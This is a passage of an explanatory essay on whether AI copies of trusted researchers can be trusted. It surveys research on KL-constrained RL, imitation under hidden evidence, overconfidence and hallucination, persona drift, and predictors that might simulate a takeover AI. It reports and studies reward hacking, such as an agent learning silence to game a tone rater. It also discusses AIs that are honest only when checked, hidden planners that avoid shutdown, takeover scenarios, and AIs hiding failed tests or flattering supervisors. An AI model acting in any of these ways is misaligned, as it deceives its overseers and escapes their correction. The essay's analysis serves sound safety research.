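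More data helps very little with this problem. As the record grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet gets more complicated, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. They mention that makers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still encounter new road conditions.

One in a million sounds safe enough, and when the imitator runs on its own it may be. RL changes the odds because it searches for whatever pays. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that when training subtracts a penalty for divergence from the reward, the best policy has a simple form:

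new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward)

where the reward is in units of the penalty. An act that the imitator gives one chance in a million needs a reward only about 14 units higher than the alternatives to become as likely as all of them together.

Cohen and colleagues tried a small version of this in which an RL agent had to stay close to Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher chatting with a student, played by Mixtral, and earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by a total of either 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

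With an allowance of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. A silent teacher tends to get a silent student, and the rating program scored an empty reply at 0.5 out of 1, so a long exchange of silences earned a good total score. The agent used most of its allowance establishing the silence in the first few turns, and staying silent after that used almost none. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With 10 nats, it used the silent strategy only part of the time.

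An allowance of 10 nats should rule out anything rarer than about 1 in 22,000 in the model's training data, since e¹⁰ is about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who says, "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent had probably moved further from real people than its allowance suggested, because the model gave silent teachers a higher probability than the people behind the data would.

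When they lengthened the conversations but kept the same limit on total divergence, the teacher was silent about as often or more often, even though the divergence per word had fallen. They therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence. Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and preferred the original Mixtral to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

The experiment used a crude reward and an old model, Mixtral, which imitates the internet at large rather than a vetted person. Silence is simple and earns high reward, so the result does not test the claim that behaviour that earns high reward tends to be simple. Cohen and colleagues say that both their base model and their training were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. They did show that an RL agent can exploit an imitator's open-mindedness while diverging little from it, and that step of the argument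 doesn't depend on the idealised setting.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Their alternative limits the agent's divergence from the conservative imitator. As long as the true hypothesis is on its shortlist, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the researcher would. The agent's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from her, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of her. If she would never do something, the agent can't do it either. They call this principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do", since the agent now has to avoid whatever she might refuse to do, as well as what she would definitely refuse.

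A conservative imitator sometimes has no acceptable action. If its hypotheses predict entirely different actions, it gives every option a probability near zero and has to stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that staying close to human behaviour limits what a superhuman system could achieve. They expect performance that is "decently superhuman" but short of the best possible. An AI trying to cure malaria, for example, may well need to take steps that no researcher would have thought of, and it would have to ask about each of them.

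The paper reports no test of the idea, because the conservative imitator is impractical here, as it is elsewhere. As a rough substitute, a developer could train several models and take the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action. But the paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where the outcome could be catastrophic, unless someone can argue convincingly that the models together cover every important possibility about the person.

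Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address the problem through reward in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it thinks some actions might bring a huge loss. Once it has done consistently well, it becomes wary of novel schemes because it has a lot to lose. A trusted human mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected return drops below a fixed threshold.

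They prove that such an agent performs nearly as well as its best mentor in the long run. They also prove that, when acting for itself, it never does any kind of thing that has a simple description before a mentor has done it. This targets the weakness in the ordinary leash, where the agent could wait for a simple unprecedented event and then act without restraint. It also means that the agent's safety depends on the mentors, who have to remain on call, because once a mentor does something new, the agent is free to do it too.

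## Can a copy sound as sure as the expert without knowing what the expert knew?

The arguments so far assume that the copy and the researcher work from the same history. In practice, she knows a lot that isn't in the record the copy trains on. She might write "this is definitely a bug in the test code" after spending an afternoon with the lab notes and remembering a similar bug from two years ago. The copy trains on that sentence without access to the notes or the memory. Log loss rewards it for predicting her words, including "definitely", so it learns to sound sure wherever she would have.

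### Right 52% of the time, certain every time

Suppose a strange experimental result always has one of two explanations, A or B. The researcher reads the raw logs, so she always knows which is right and says so with certainty. The imitator never sees the logs, and the evidence it does see makes A 60% likely.

Write v for what the imitator sees and e for the evidence only she has. The probability that she writes a sentence x, given v alone, is

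P(x | v) = Σ P(x | v, e) · P(e | v)

where the sum covers everything the logs might show. They point to A 60% of the time, and then she always writes "certainly A". So the best possible prediction from v is "certainly A" with probability 0.6 and "certainly B" with probability 0.4. No other prediction from v has a lower average log loss, which here is about 0.67 nats per question.

This imitator writes "certainly A" 60% of the time and "certainly B" 40% of the time, regardless of what the logs show. The chance that A is true and it writes A is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that B is true and it writes B is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. It is therefore right 52% of the time, although it always sounds certain. Always guessing A would be right 60% of the time.

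This is not a fault in the training, because the imitator's divergence from her is exactly zero on the text it is given. The chain-rule argument fails because it assumes histories that contain everything that has happened, and the imitator's history leaves out the logs. The same words are also followed by different results. The next experiment always confirms "certainly A" when she writes it, but only 60% of the time when the copy does.

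The cautious imitator proposed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which asks the person when its hypotheses about her disagree, would not catch this either. With enough data, all its surviving hypotheses predict her words in the same 60 to 40 proportion, so it doesn't ask.

An error also affects what the copy writes next, because once it has written "certainly A", its most likely next sentences are the ones the expert would write if A were true. If a conclusion rests on five independent judgments like this one, each with a 52% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.52⁵, or about 4%.

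### From copied confidence to hallucination

The AI researcher Leo Gao described the problem in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning means training an imitator on recorded actions, and calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are right. Gao pointed out that an imitator producing a sentence in effect guesses the evidence it can't see, then acts as confidently as if it had seen it. If the developer forgets to supply some fact, the output doesn't show that it was missing.

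Gao also noticed that the same problem can arise when the expert has no hidden evidence. If a person is good at mental arithmetic and rarely uses a calculator, an imitator that is worse at arithmetic will use the calculator just as rarely. Similarly, a copy of a researcher who has worked out a proof in her head can have all her premises and still be unable to find the proof. An imitator that knows more than the person gathers information it doesn't need and then decides as badly as the person would have, which wastes effort but is usually less dangerous.

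In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, used similar reasoning to explain why language models hallucinate, or confidently produce falsehoods. In his example, reported by The Decoder, a model is fine-tuned on a question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. The correct answer, "Solo", teaches the model to use what it learned in its original training if that training covered the film, and to guess if it didn't. The people who write the answers can't tell which of these they are teaching. A researcher's record would be full of answers that teach the model to guess, because she reports things that no base model has had a chance to learn.

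In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) extended the argument to models that learn from another model's answers and concluded that truthful answers require RL. A commenter objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer hallucinations after supervised training than in the base model or after RL. Another replied that the advantage over RL was small and held only for the largest model.

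In a controlled test, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on sets of questions with different shares of unknown facts. They classed a fact as unknown if the base model never answered the question correctly in 170 tries. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the worse it did on other questions. When they trained it only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, its accuracy on the test questions was 25.8%, compared with 37.5% if they stopped early. On test questions that the base model had reliably answered, accuracy was 55.8% after the full training and 95.6% with early stopping.

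The damage spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training set, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect but found a different main cause. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds completely, but its accuracy on real places fell by up to 39 percentage points with the city-like names and by at most 4 with the random identifiers. A learned habit of answering without grounds should have done similar harm in both cases, so new facts seem to damage stored facts that resemble them.

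So the drop in accuracy supports Schulman's explanation less than it first appeared to. Gao's argument is unaffected, because Kaplan and colleagues measured how a model forgets what it once knew, and Gao was concerned with what the copy never knew. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, come closer to testing Gao's point. They found that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to mirror the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in its training data. If a researcher's record contains firm verdicts on results unfamiliar to her copy, the copy will probably give firm verdicts on other unfamiliar results too.

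### What the probabilities know and the sentence hides

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a well-trained base model will make errors even if its training data contain none. For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, its error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong. Many of the facts in one researcher's notes appear only once anywhere.

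Kalai and colleagues also report that base models are often well calibrated. This doesn't contradict Gao, because they mean the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs, while Gao meant the confidence a reader finds in the output. The imitator in the example is perfectly calibrated in the first sense, since it assigns "certainly A" a probability of 0.6 and A is right 60% of the time. But the reader sees only a sentence containing the word "certainly", not the 0.6 probability.

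Recent measurements suggest that the confidence a model states often doesn't reflect what it knows. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models carry fairly accurate internal information about whether their answers are right, but that their stated confidence varies almost independently of it. The directions that represent the two inside the network are nearly at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

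These are general-purpose assistants, not copies of anyone, and their makers have trained them to do much besides imitate. How developers grade them may be partly to blame. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that admits doubt. An imitator that never trained on such tests would not face that pressure.

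Tracing a model's stated confidence to its training data gives better evidence that confidence can be copied. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) compares how much that confidence is influenced by training examples about the question's subject and by examples that merely contain expressions of confidence. On five question-answering benchmarks, the models relied partly on the second kind, which suggests that they had learned to mimic the wording of certainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) finds that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, seems to be assertive by default and to hedge only when particular internal features override this. Larger models and models that reason at length tend to be less overconfident, so a copy built on a frontier model might do better than these results suggest.

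### When the expert sees more than the learner

Researchers in causal inference have studied the same difficulty in settings that don't involve language. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) ask when a learner can match an expert who has different sensory inputs. Their criterion determines whether a diagram of what causes what is enough, on its own, to show that imitation is possible. When it isn't, the statistics of the expert's recorded behaviour sometimes still make imitation possible.

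*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a driving example in which the human driver can hear car horns but the learner has only video. With front, rear and side cameras, the learner can still reproduce the driver's decisions perfectly, because the three views together are enough to work them out. Without the side cameras, the driver scores 1 and every policy open to the learner scores 0.5, no matter how many recordings of the driver it has.

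A copy therefore doesn't need to know everything the researcher knew, as long as what it knows determines what she would decide. It may also be able to learn the missing facts as it works. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) reports that learners that practise in the environment and use the whole history can, in the long run, match an expert who knows more than they do, provided the history reveals the missing facts and the learners can recover from early mistakes. Learners that have only recordings of the expert struggle. A model trained on a researcher's papers and then put to work is much closer to the learners that have only recordings.

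Two further problems can push the copy's accuracy below the 52% in the example. One is causal confusion, in which the learner relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's reason. Suppose the researcher becomes sure of a result, and makes a neat chart of it, after she repeats the experiment. An imitator that sees the charts but not the repeats may write with her full confidence about any result with a neat chart. The other problem is a change in the hidden facts. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that imitation can then fail catastrophically if success depends on those facts. If the copy moves to a new laboratory where B is the right explanation 90% of the time, and nothing it can see reflects the change, it will be right only 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) and sound just as sure.

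### Giving the copy her evidence

The direct remedy is to give the copy access to the logs. In the example this solves the problem completely, because v now includes e. The best imitator then writes "certainly A" exactly when the expert would, and the argument from equivalence applies again. Developers can partly test this remedy by withholding a document and seeing whether the copy's conclusions change.

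Gao thought it impractical in general to give a copy everything the expert knew, because so much of what people know is implicit. A researcher may distrust a dataset because of a colleague's remark at lunch, and not remember the reason. The developer can supply only the evidence that somebody wrote down, and the copy will fill the gaps with guesses.

Letting the copy look things up helps only partly, because it learns to check as often as the researcher did, and she checked when she was unsure. Suppose she knows nine of ten claims and looks up the other one. A copy that knows only six will still tend to look up about one and guess at the other three. To make it check more often, the developer has to train it to behave less like her.

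### Training the copy to state its own confidence

The other remedy leaves the copy without the logs but trains it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Gekhman and colleagues tried a simple version by replacing the answers to unknown questions in the training set with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the ordinary model answered all of them and got 43.0% right. Per 100 questions, the cautious model gave fewer right answers (about 36 instead of 43) but also fewer wrong ones (about 22 instead of 57).

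*It's All Training* (2026) reports success with a different approach, training models from the start on reasoning texts that mark individual claims as confident or uncertain. In models with at least 350 million parameters, outputs were less accurate when their reasoning contained mostly uncertainty markers. In a model with 56 million parameters, the markers were unrelated to accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. In the example, guessing A would have an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so the copy should say "I don't know".

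Gao hoped that RL would improve calibration, since an agent that is consistently overconfident earns less reward. Results since then are mixed, and *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites work in which calibration got worse after RL. This needn't contradict Gao, because ordinary rewards for right answers penalise a confident wrong answer no more than a hesitant one.

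Even a reward for calibration may not work well on a faithful imitator. The imitator in the example never hedges, so RL has no hedges to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this problem in reasoning models. If a model nearly always states the same confidence, RL gets too few examples of anything else to learn from. The paper proposes using supervised training to widen the range of stated confidence before RL begins. A copy that has learned a decisive researcher's voice well would need more of this training than a poor copy.

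Each of these methods also gives up some of the resemblance that was the reason for trusting the copy:

| What the copy writes in the example | Right | Stated confidence | Match with her record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly A" 60% of the time, "certainly B" 40% | 52% | 100% | As close as possible |
| Always "A, with 60% confidence" | 60% | 60% | None; she never wrote it |

The second copy is plainly more useful and better calibrated, but its log loss on her record is infinite because it gives zero probability to everything she wrote. Even a copy that hedged half the time and otherwise matched the best imitator would have an average loss of 1.37 nats instead of 0.67. Gao wanted a penalty that is small for changes to calibration and large for all other changes, but the usual penalty on KL divergence doesn't distinguish between them.

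The hedging copy is arguably still a copy of her, because an honest researcher without the logs would also have written "A, with 60% confidence". The copy would be imitating what she *would* say with the copy's evidence. This is the better target, and it is close to what honesty in a copy ought to mean. But her record shows what she said with her own evidence, so the developer can no longer check the copy against it. It would help if she were willing to make a new record by spending some weeks working only from what the copy will see, on problems she doesn't already know. Otherwise the developer has to show by testing that the copy's confidence is accurate, as with any other AI system.

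A copy's calibration is easiest to test on questions with known answers, which most research questions don't have. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that the internal confidence behind a given hedging phrase shifts from one dataset to another. A copy's "probably" might therefore reflect 70% confidence on trivia but a different level when the question is why a training run failed. Good calibration also doesn't make a copy knowledgeable, since a well-calibrated copy will still be wrong on four in ten of the answers it gives with 60% confidence.

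A developer can avoid some of this by leaving the imitator unchanged and measuring its doubt by comparing repeated answers. If she draws five separate answers to the question in the example, the chance that all five agree is 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%, so she will usually see the disagreement. The imitation stays just as faithful, but the method depends on the imitator's probabilities being sound, and it can't reveal a mistake that the copy makes every time.

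### Reading the expert's tone

Colleagues learn how often a researcher is right when she says "certainly", and they use this to decide what to check. Suppose a manager reads 100 of her conclusions. She hedges on 20, which he checks, and the other 80 are right. Her copy also hedges on 20 of 100. If its confident conclusions are no more accurate than those in the example, about 38 of the other 80 are wrong, and he checks none of them.

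Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Wired for Overconfidence* that overstated confidence can mislead users, though their experiments tested models, not readers. The problem is probably worse when a model imitates a known person. A stranger might doubt a confident paragraph from a machine, but someone who has worked with the researcher for ten years has good reason to trust her voice, and her voice is the easiest thing for training to reproduce.

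The manager would do better to ignore the copy's tone and ask for evidence. Schulman recommended that models retrieve and cite their sources. If the copy has to cite a log entry for each claim it calls certain, the manager can read the entries and will know to check any claim without one.

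## Is the model the researcher, or something else predicting the researcher?

An imitator that cannot see the laboratory's logs can predict the researcher better by learning to guess what the logs contained. She never needed that ability because she could open the logs. The imitator may therefore become less like her internally as it learns to sound more like her.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, made this objection in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPTs are the language models behind ChatGPT.

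### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. To write a line, the author picks two primes, say 89 and 97, multiplies them and types "8633, 89, 97". A model predicting that line is given 8633 first and has to find the factors. If the primes had 300 digits, the author's computer could still multiply them almost instantly, but no known method would let an ordinary computer factor the product in a reasonable time.

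Yudkowsky does not expect language models to factor such numbers, but the example shows that log loss would reward a model for doing it, although the author never did. Ordinary text poses the same problem in milder forms. A scientist writing a results section copies down what happened, but a model predicting that section has to work out what would happen. An author may revise a paragraph for days, but the model has to predict each word in a fixed and fairly small number of computing steps. Yudkowsky's simplest case is a person who makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". This takes no skill, but a mind that heard the first three words and gave "mongo" a 20% chance would have to know that person extraordinarily well.

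He concludes that GPTs train on a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they came to think as humans do. Several commenters thought this went too far. A perfect score would take superhuman ability, but no model gets a perfect score, and predicting text well enough to pass for an ordinary person is much easier. One reviewer of the post added that, for whether models think like people, the difference between the tasks matters more than the difficulty.

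The weaker claim still holds despite these criticisms. Training on a researcher's record rewards whatever predicts the record, whether or not the same thing went on in her head.

### The actress

Suppose an actress can predict which mistakes a woman will make, and plays her on stage, mistakes included. Yudkowsky points out that the actress need not be as error-prone as the woman. Likewise, an actress can deliver an honest character's lines perfectly without being honest.

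By the chain-rule argument, an actress who gave the right performance in every possible situation would be as safe as the person she plays. But a developer sees only some performances and has to guess the rest. For the real person, the developer can base that guess on her honesty, which explains her past behaviour and should continue. An actress's past behaviour has a different explanation, so the years of vetting are much weaker evidence of what the actress will do next.

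In 2025, Yudkowsky applied the image of the actress to Clymer's proposal to simulate researchers. Commenting on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, he wrote that he didn't think anyone could train an actress to simulate him "without her going dangerous". He thought a mind capable of this would already have started to reflect on itself and pull itself together. Clymer replied that he would not be surprised if such simulators became dangerous by default, but that people could study the problem and work to avoid it. The two then disagreed about whether a long chain of such simulators could stay safe.

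Yudkowsky's remark makes a stronger claim than his 2023 post does. A model can differ from what it predicts without being dangerous, as a weather model differs from a storm. For this difference to make an imitator untrustworthy, the predictor must have preferences about something besides predicting, and those preferences must be able to change what it writes. A human actress meets both conditions because she has interests outside the role and can stop performing. Comparing the model to an actress is therefore persuasive, but it assumes much of what the argument has to prove. A model might get such preferences from a learned optimizer, a process inside the model that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own.

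### Both sides of the argument

Zack Davis sets out the dispute in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), a dialogue between the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir. (A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and a popular nickname for whatever lies behind a language model's friendly character.) Doomimir argues that a system can predict nice people without being nice, just as you can predict a conversation in a bar without being drunk, and that being drunk would only make the prediction harder.

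Simplicia asks why the same reasoning doesn't show that a system can predict the answers to arithmetic problems without doing arithmetic. She is referring to experiments with clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Small networks trained on some of these sums learn to place the numbers around a circle and find the answer from their positions, which lets them solve sums they were not trained on. In this case, at least, the examples were enough to produce the intended method. Simplicia says a developer needs an AI that computes nice behaviour, whether or not it feels anything.

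Doomimir replies that goodness, unlike arithmetic, doesn't have one right answer, so training on examples of it will leave strange gaps. He and Simplicia discuss an agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, and could still head there after the designers moved the coin. Simplicia notes that randomizing the coin's position in a couple of percent of training episodes is enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure.

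His question matters to anyone copying a researcher. In a record of good published papers, the goals "write what is true" and "write what reviewers will accept" lead to nearly the same sentences, much as "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same moves. A developer can add cases that separate the two goals, such as a true but unpopular result, but only after noticing the ambiguity.

Doomimir's other main argument is weaker against imitators. He says an AI may well contain an accurate model of a nice person, but there is no reason for that model to control the whole AI, any more than your beliefs about what your boss wants control your brain. Simplicia answers that this assumes an agent that already has goals and uses its model of people to do well in training. She says a language model doesn't start out that way, because "The model is the model." Doomimir replies, "For now", because he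 expects any powerful system to be able to search for ways to reach whatever goal it has. He also expects training to reward a system for steering human raters into approving of it. That last fear is reasonable for assistants, but an imitator that learns only from a researcher's record is trained without raters.

Some people who think AI is very dangerous also reject the actress story. One commenter on a later piece by Yudkowsky objected that it adds a second layer of deception. A base model can already write a speech for a lying politician, so the character it plays can deceive without another deceiver behind it making long-range plans. The commenter also argued that the system produces one word at a time and its internal state effectively resets after each, so a hidden planner could carry its plans forward only through the text it writes. The commenter later conceded that training might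 also store plans permanently in the model's parameters.

The claim about resetting seems wrong, or at least overstated. *Where is the Mind* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how a language model stores information at every position in the text and retrieves it later. By the 101st word or word fragment, each prediction by the open model Llama 3 70B can draw on 64,000 connections to earlier positions. Each connection carries 128 numbers, so together they carry far more information than the text itself.

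The commenter's better argument is that a hidden planner uses computing power that could have gone into predicting the next word, and log loss doesn't reward the planning. Another commenter found this less persuasive for models that have had a lot of RL on long tasks, where avoiding shutdown can help a model score well. A hidden planner is therefore a bigger worry in an imitator that has had a lot of RL than in one that has only learned from a record.

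### How strange would the predictor be?

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic discussed how human-like trained AIs are likely to be. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, co-written by Yudkowsky, which predicts that current methods will give AIs a tangle of alien drives. Carlsmith pointed out that training on human text gives AIs ready-made concepts of goodness, honesty and human character, whereas human evolution had no comparable starting point. Researchers who look inside the models also find many features that humans can recognize.

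Carlsmith also mentioned evidence on the other side. In one safety test, a model deciding whether to cheat wrote pages of private reasoning full of repeated, meaningless phrases about "illusions" and "marinade". He thought it plausible that future AIs would be quite alien in some respects, but didn't think this would make them catastrophic. He compared them to image classifiers, which can mistake a carefully altered photograph of a gorilla for a school bus, as no human would, yet work decently on most new pictures. When he gave the talk, he thought nobody had yet seen an AI reason that its values were alien to humans and that it should therefore take over.

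This is a good reply to the prediction of catastrophe, but it gives little reason to think the copy is as trustworthy as the researcher. A copy could be mostly harmless, fail only on strange inputs, and still differ from her in the judgments that made colleagues trust her. Her reputation is evidence about the copy only if the copy shares whatever produced her good decisions, or at least generalizes as if it did.

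### From simulators to characters

Scott Alexander's essay *Janus Simulators* recalls that early writers on AI safety had no powerful AIs to study, so they speculated about what might motivate one. One possibility was an agent, an AI that pursues a built-in goal without further instruction. In 2022 a writer using the name janus proposed a different picture of language models in the essay *Simulators*. In this picture, a model trained by prediction can play out whatever situation the text describes. A comment on Yudkowsky's post quotes janus's definition of a simulator, which covers any model that learns to predict data, from natural language to game states.

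According to Beckmann and Butlin, this view holds that the characters are temporary products of role-play and that the model is deeply unlike an individual. They contrast it with a newer view, which Marks and colleagues (2026) call the persona selection model. A persona is a consistent character that the model can write as. In this newer view, post-training shapes the persona of a helpful assistant, drawing on characters the model learned from human text. By default, the model then predicts what that assistant would do.

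Applied to a copy, this means that training on a researcher's record wouldn't build her values from nothing. It would make some characters more likely and others less. In an idealised version, the model does this by Bayes' rule:

P(character | record) ∝ P(record | character) · P(character)

A character gains probability if it predicts the record well and was plausible to begin with. This could help the developer a great deal, because if the record points to an honest person, the copy can use everything the model has learned about honest people, even in situations the researcher never faced. An employer reasons in roughly the same way when he expects a candid employee to stay candid.

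The researcher's record may fit several characters. Suppose one is always honest and another is honest only when somebody might check, and the model initially gives the honest one odds of 99 to 1. Both would write published papers the same way, because papers can be checked, so ten thousand papers would leave the odds unchanged. Suppose the honest character would always report a failure that nobody else could have discovered, and the other would do so only one time in ten. One such report in the record would then raise the odds to 990 to 1, and three would raise them to 99,000 to 1. These few cases are better evidence for the developer than all the papers, but they are hard to find, because anything in the record is something somebody could have read.

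Training on a narrow set of examples can also produce the wrong character. Beckmann and Butlin discuss *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving like a fairly coherent "evil" character in unrelated contexts. A safety researcher may have hundreds of deliberately broken programs in her files because she was testing tools that detect them. Without that context, those files might train the copy to act like someone who writes broken programs with bad intentions.

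### Drifting out of character

Even if training selects the right character, the model may not keep to it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and jester, and recorded its internal activity while it answered 240 questions in each role. They then averaged that activity to get a direction for each role. In all three models, the main difference between roles was how much they resembled the ordinary assistant, with evaluators and reviewers at the assistant-like end and bards and ghosts at the other.

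The assistant axis is a model's average activity as the assistant minus its average activity in other roles. Some of this axis seems to exist before post-training. Pushing two base models along it made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with descriptions of helpful human jobs, such as therapist or consultant. This fits the persona selection view, in which the assistant comes from characters learned before post-training.

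The drift experiments used other AI systems to play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant persona when users asked for help with coding or writing. They moved well away from it when users talked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI and whether it is self-aware. The user's latest message strongly predicted where the model would be on its next turn, accounting for 53% to 77% of the variation, so a single message can matter a good deal. The message only weakly predicted how far the model would move from its previous position.

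The kinds of message that caused drift are a problem for a copied safety researcher. They included requests to reflect on the model's own processes, which a safety researcher might make every day, and requests to write in a particular author's voice, which is close to the copy's purpose. The models did not drift when asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether drift does harm. They started 2,750 conversations with different roles and questions, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the assistant, the more often Qwen complied, with a moderate correlation (0.39 to 0.52). Distance didn't fully explain compliance, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away but the demon complied more often. Instructions written to make a model adopt a compliant character produced harmful answers 65% to 89%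 of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same requests without them.

Their remedy, activation capping, sets a floor on how assistant-like the model's internal activity can be. With a floor of 10, the method adds 3 to a measured value of 7 and leaves a value of 12 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful responses to those instructions by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

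Lu and colleagues studied fairly small models and measured distance from a generic assistant, so the rates may not carry over to a copy of one researcher, but the method might. A developer could record a copy's average internal activity while it reproduced work the researcher had done, then watch for departures from that average during new work. But the copy could stay close to the average on a subject where the researcher would have changed her mind, so staying close would not prove that it was still deciding as she would.

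### Who would have written this?

Developers want copies that do better research than anyone has done yet, but John Wentworth thinks asking a predictor for such work is risky. Suppose someone asks a model for a post that Wentworth will write in 2050. If the model generalizes poorly, the post will contain nothing new. If it generalizes very well, it may correctly predict that AI will have taken over by then, and write what a superhuman AI would write while pretending to be Wentworth. That could include whatever would persuade readers to help the AI. Useful requests lie somewhere between these extremes, and he says nobody knows how wide that range is.

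The better the paper the developer asks for, the less likely it is that the predicted author is the researcher, because the quality of the work can be evidence about who wrote it. Suppose the model assigns a 30% chance that an AI is writing under the researcher's name on some future date, and that an AI would be 100 times as likely as she would to produce the result described in the request. The odds that the author is an AI are then 30 × 100 to 70 × 1, a probability of about 98%. If the developer had asked for a result that either was equally likely to produce, the probability would have stayed at 30%.

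One commenter suggested asking the model for the work of somebody who has spent 30 years in a stable environment that is good for research. Wentworth answered that all of the model's training text comes from our world, so the request would produce what a present-day author imagines such a researcher writing. That wouldn't help if present-day authors don't know the answer. He thought developers would have to alter the model's internal workings to get what such a researcher would actually write, and he doubted that anyone could yet do this for something so complicated.

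Telling the model that no AI has taken over may not help either. If the model gives humanity one chance in 32 of avoiding a takeover, this restricts it to the best thirty-second of futures. If the chance is one in a million, Wentworth expects most of the remaining futures to be bizarre, for example because an asteroid or a nuclear war ended AI research, and hardly any to contain researchers working in peace. The effect depends on the model's estimate of the chance, not the developer's.

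Clymer's proposal avoids some of this, because a simulated researcher can start from today's date. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested another partial fix, having the copy repeat a single day with notes from earlier rounds, but admitted that a milder form of the problem would remain if an AI might already be in control during that day. Other commenters preferred to run many copies of present-day researchers side by side and have humans check their most promising ideas. Wentworth's advice to anyone without a better plan was to ask for research from the near future and read it before asking for more.

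A copy's own history may also give a good predictor strong evidence that the author is an AI, for example if it shows machine-speed replies and thousands of experiments running at once. The most accurate continuation may then be what an AI in that position would write, and human text contains many stories about what such AIs do.

The writer Gwern Branwen explored a version of this in a 2022 story. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, an imitator comes to treat its recent actions as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, continues that origin story as it expects it to go, and so takes over. Branwen considered the scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

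Cohen and Hutter reply that humans produced the data, so an imitator has no reason to prefer the explanation that its text comes from a story, unless someone deliberately starts one. Even then, they argue, the imitator would be predicting a human author, who can write that a superintelligence takes over the world but doesn't know how to do it, so the text would contain no plan that worked. They suggest that if someone typed such a story into a document while the character's actions were connected to the internet, not much would happen.

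The second reply, like their main argument, is convincing about extinction but not about lesser misconduct. An ordinary novelist can easily invent an AI that hides a failed test or flatters its supervisor, and writing the words may be all it takes to commit those acts. The first reply also looks weaker for a copy at work than for an imitator in general, because the copy's text really does come from an AI, and nobody has to start a story to make it look that way.

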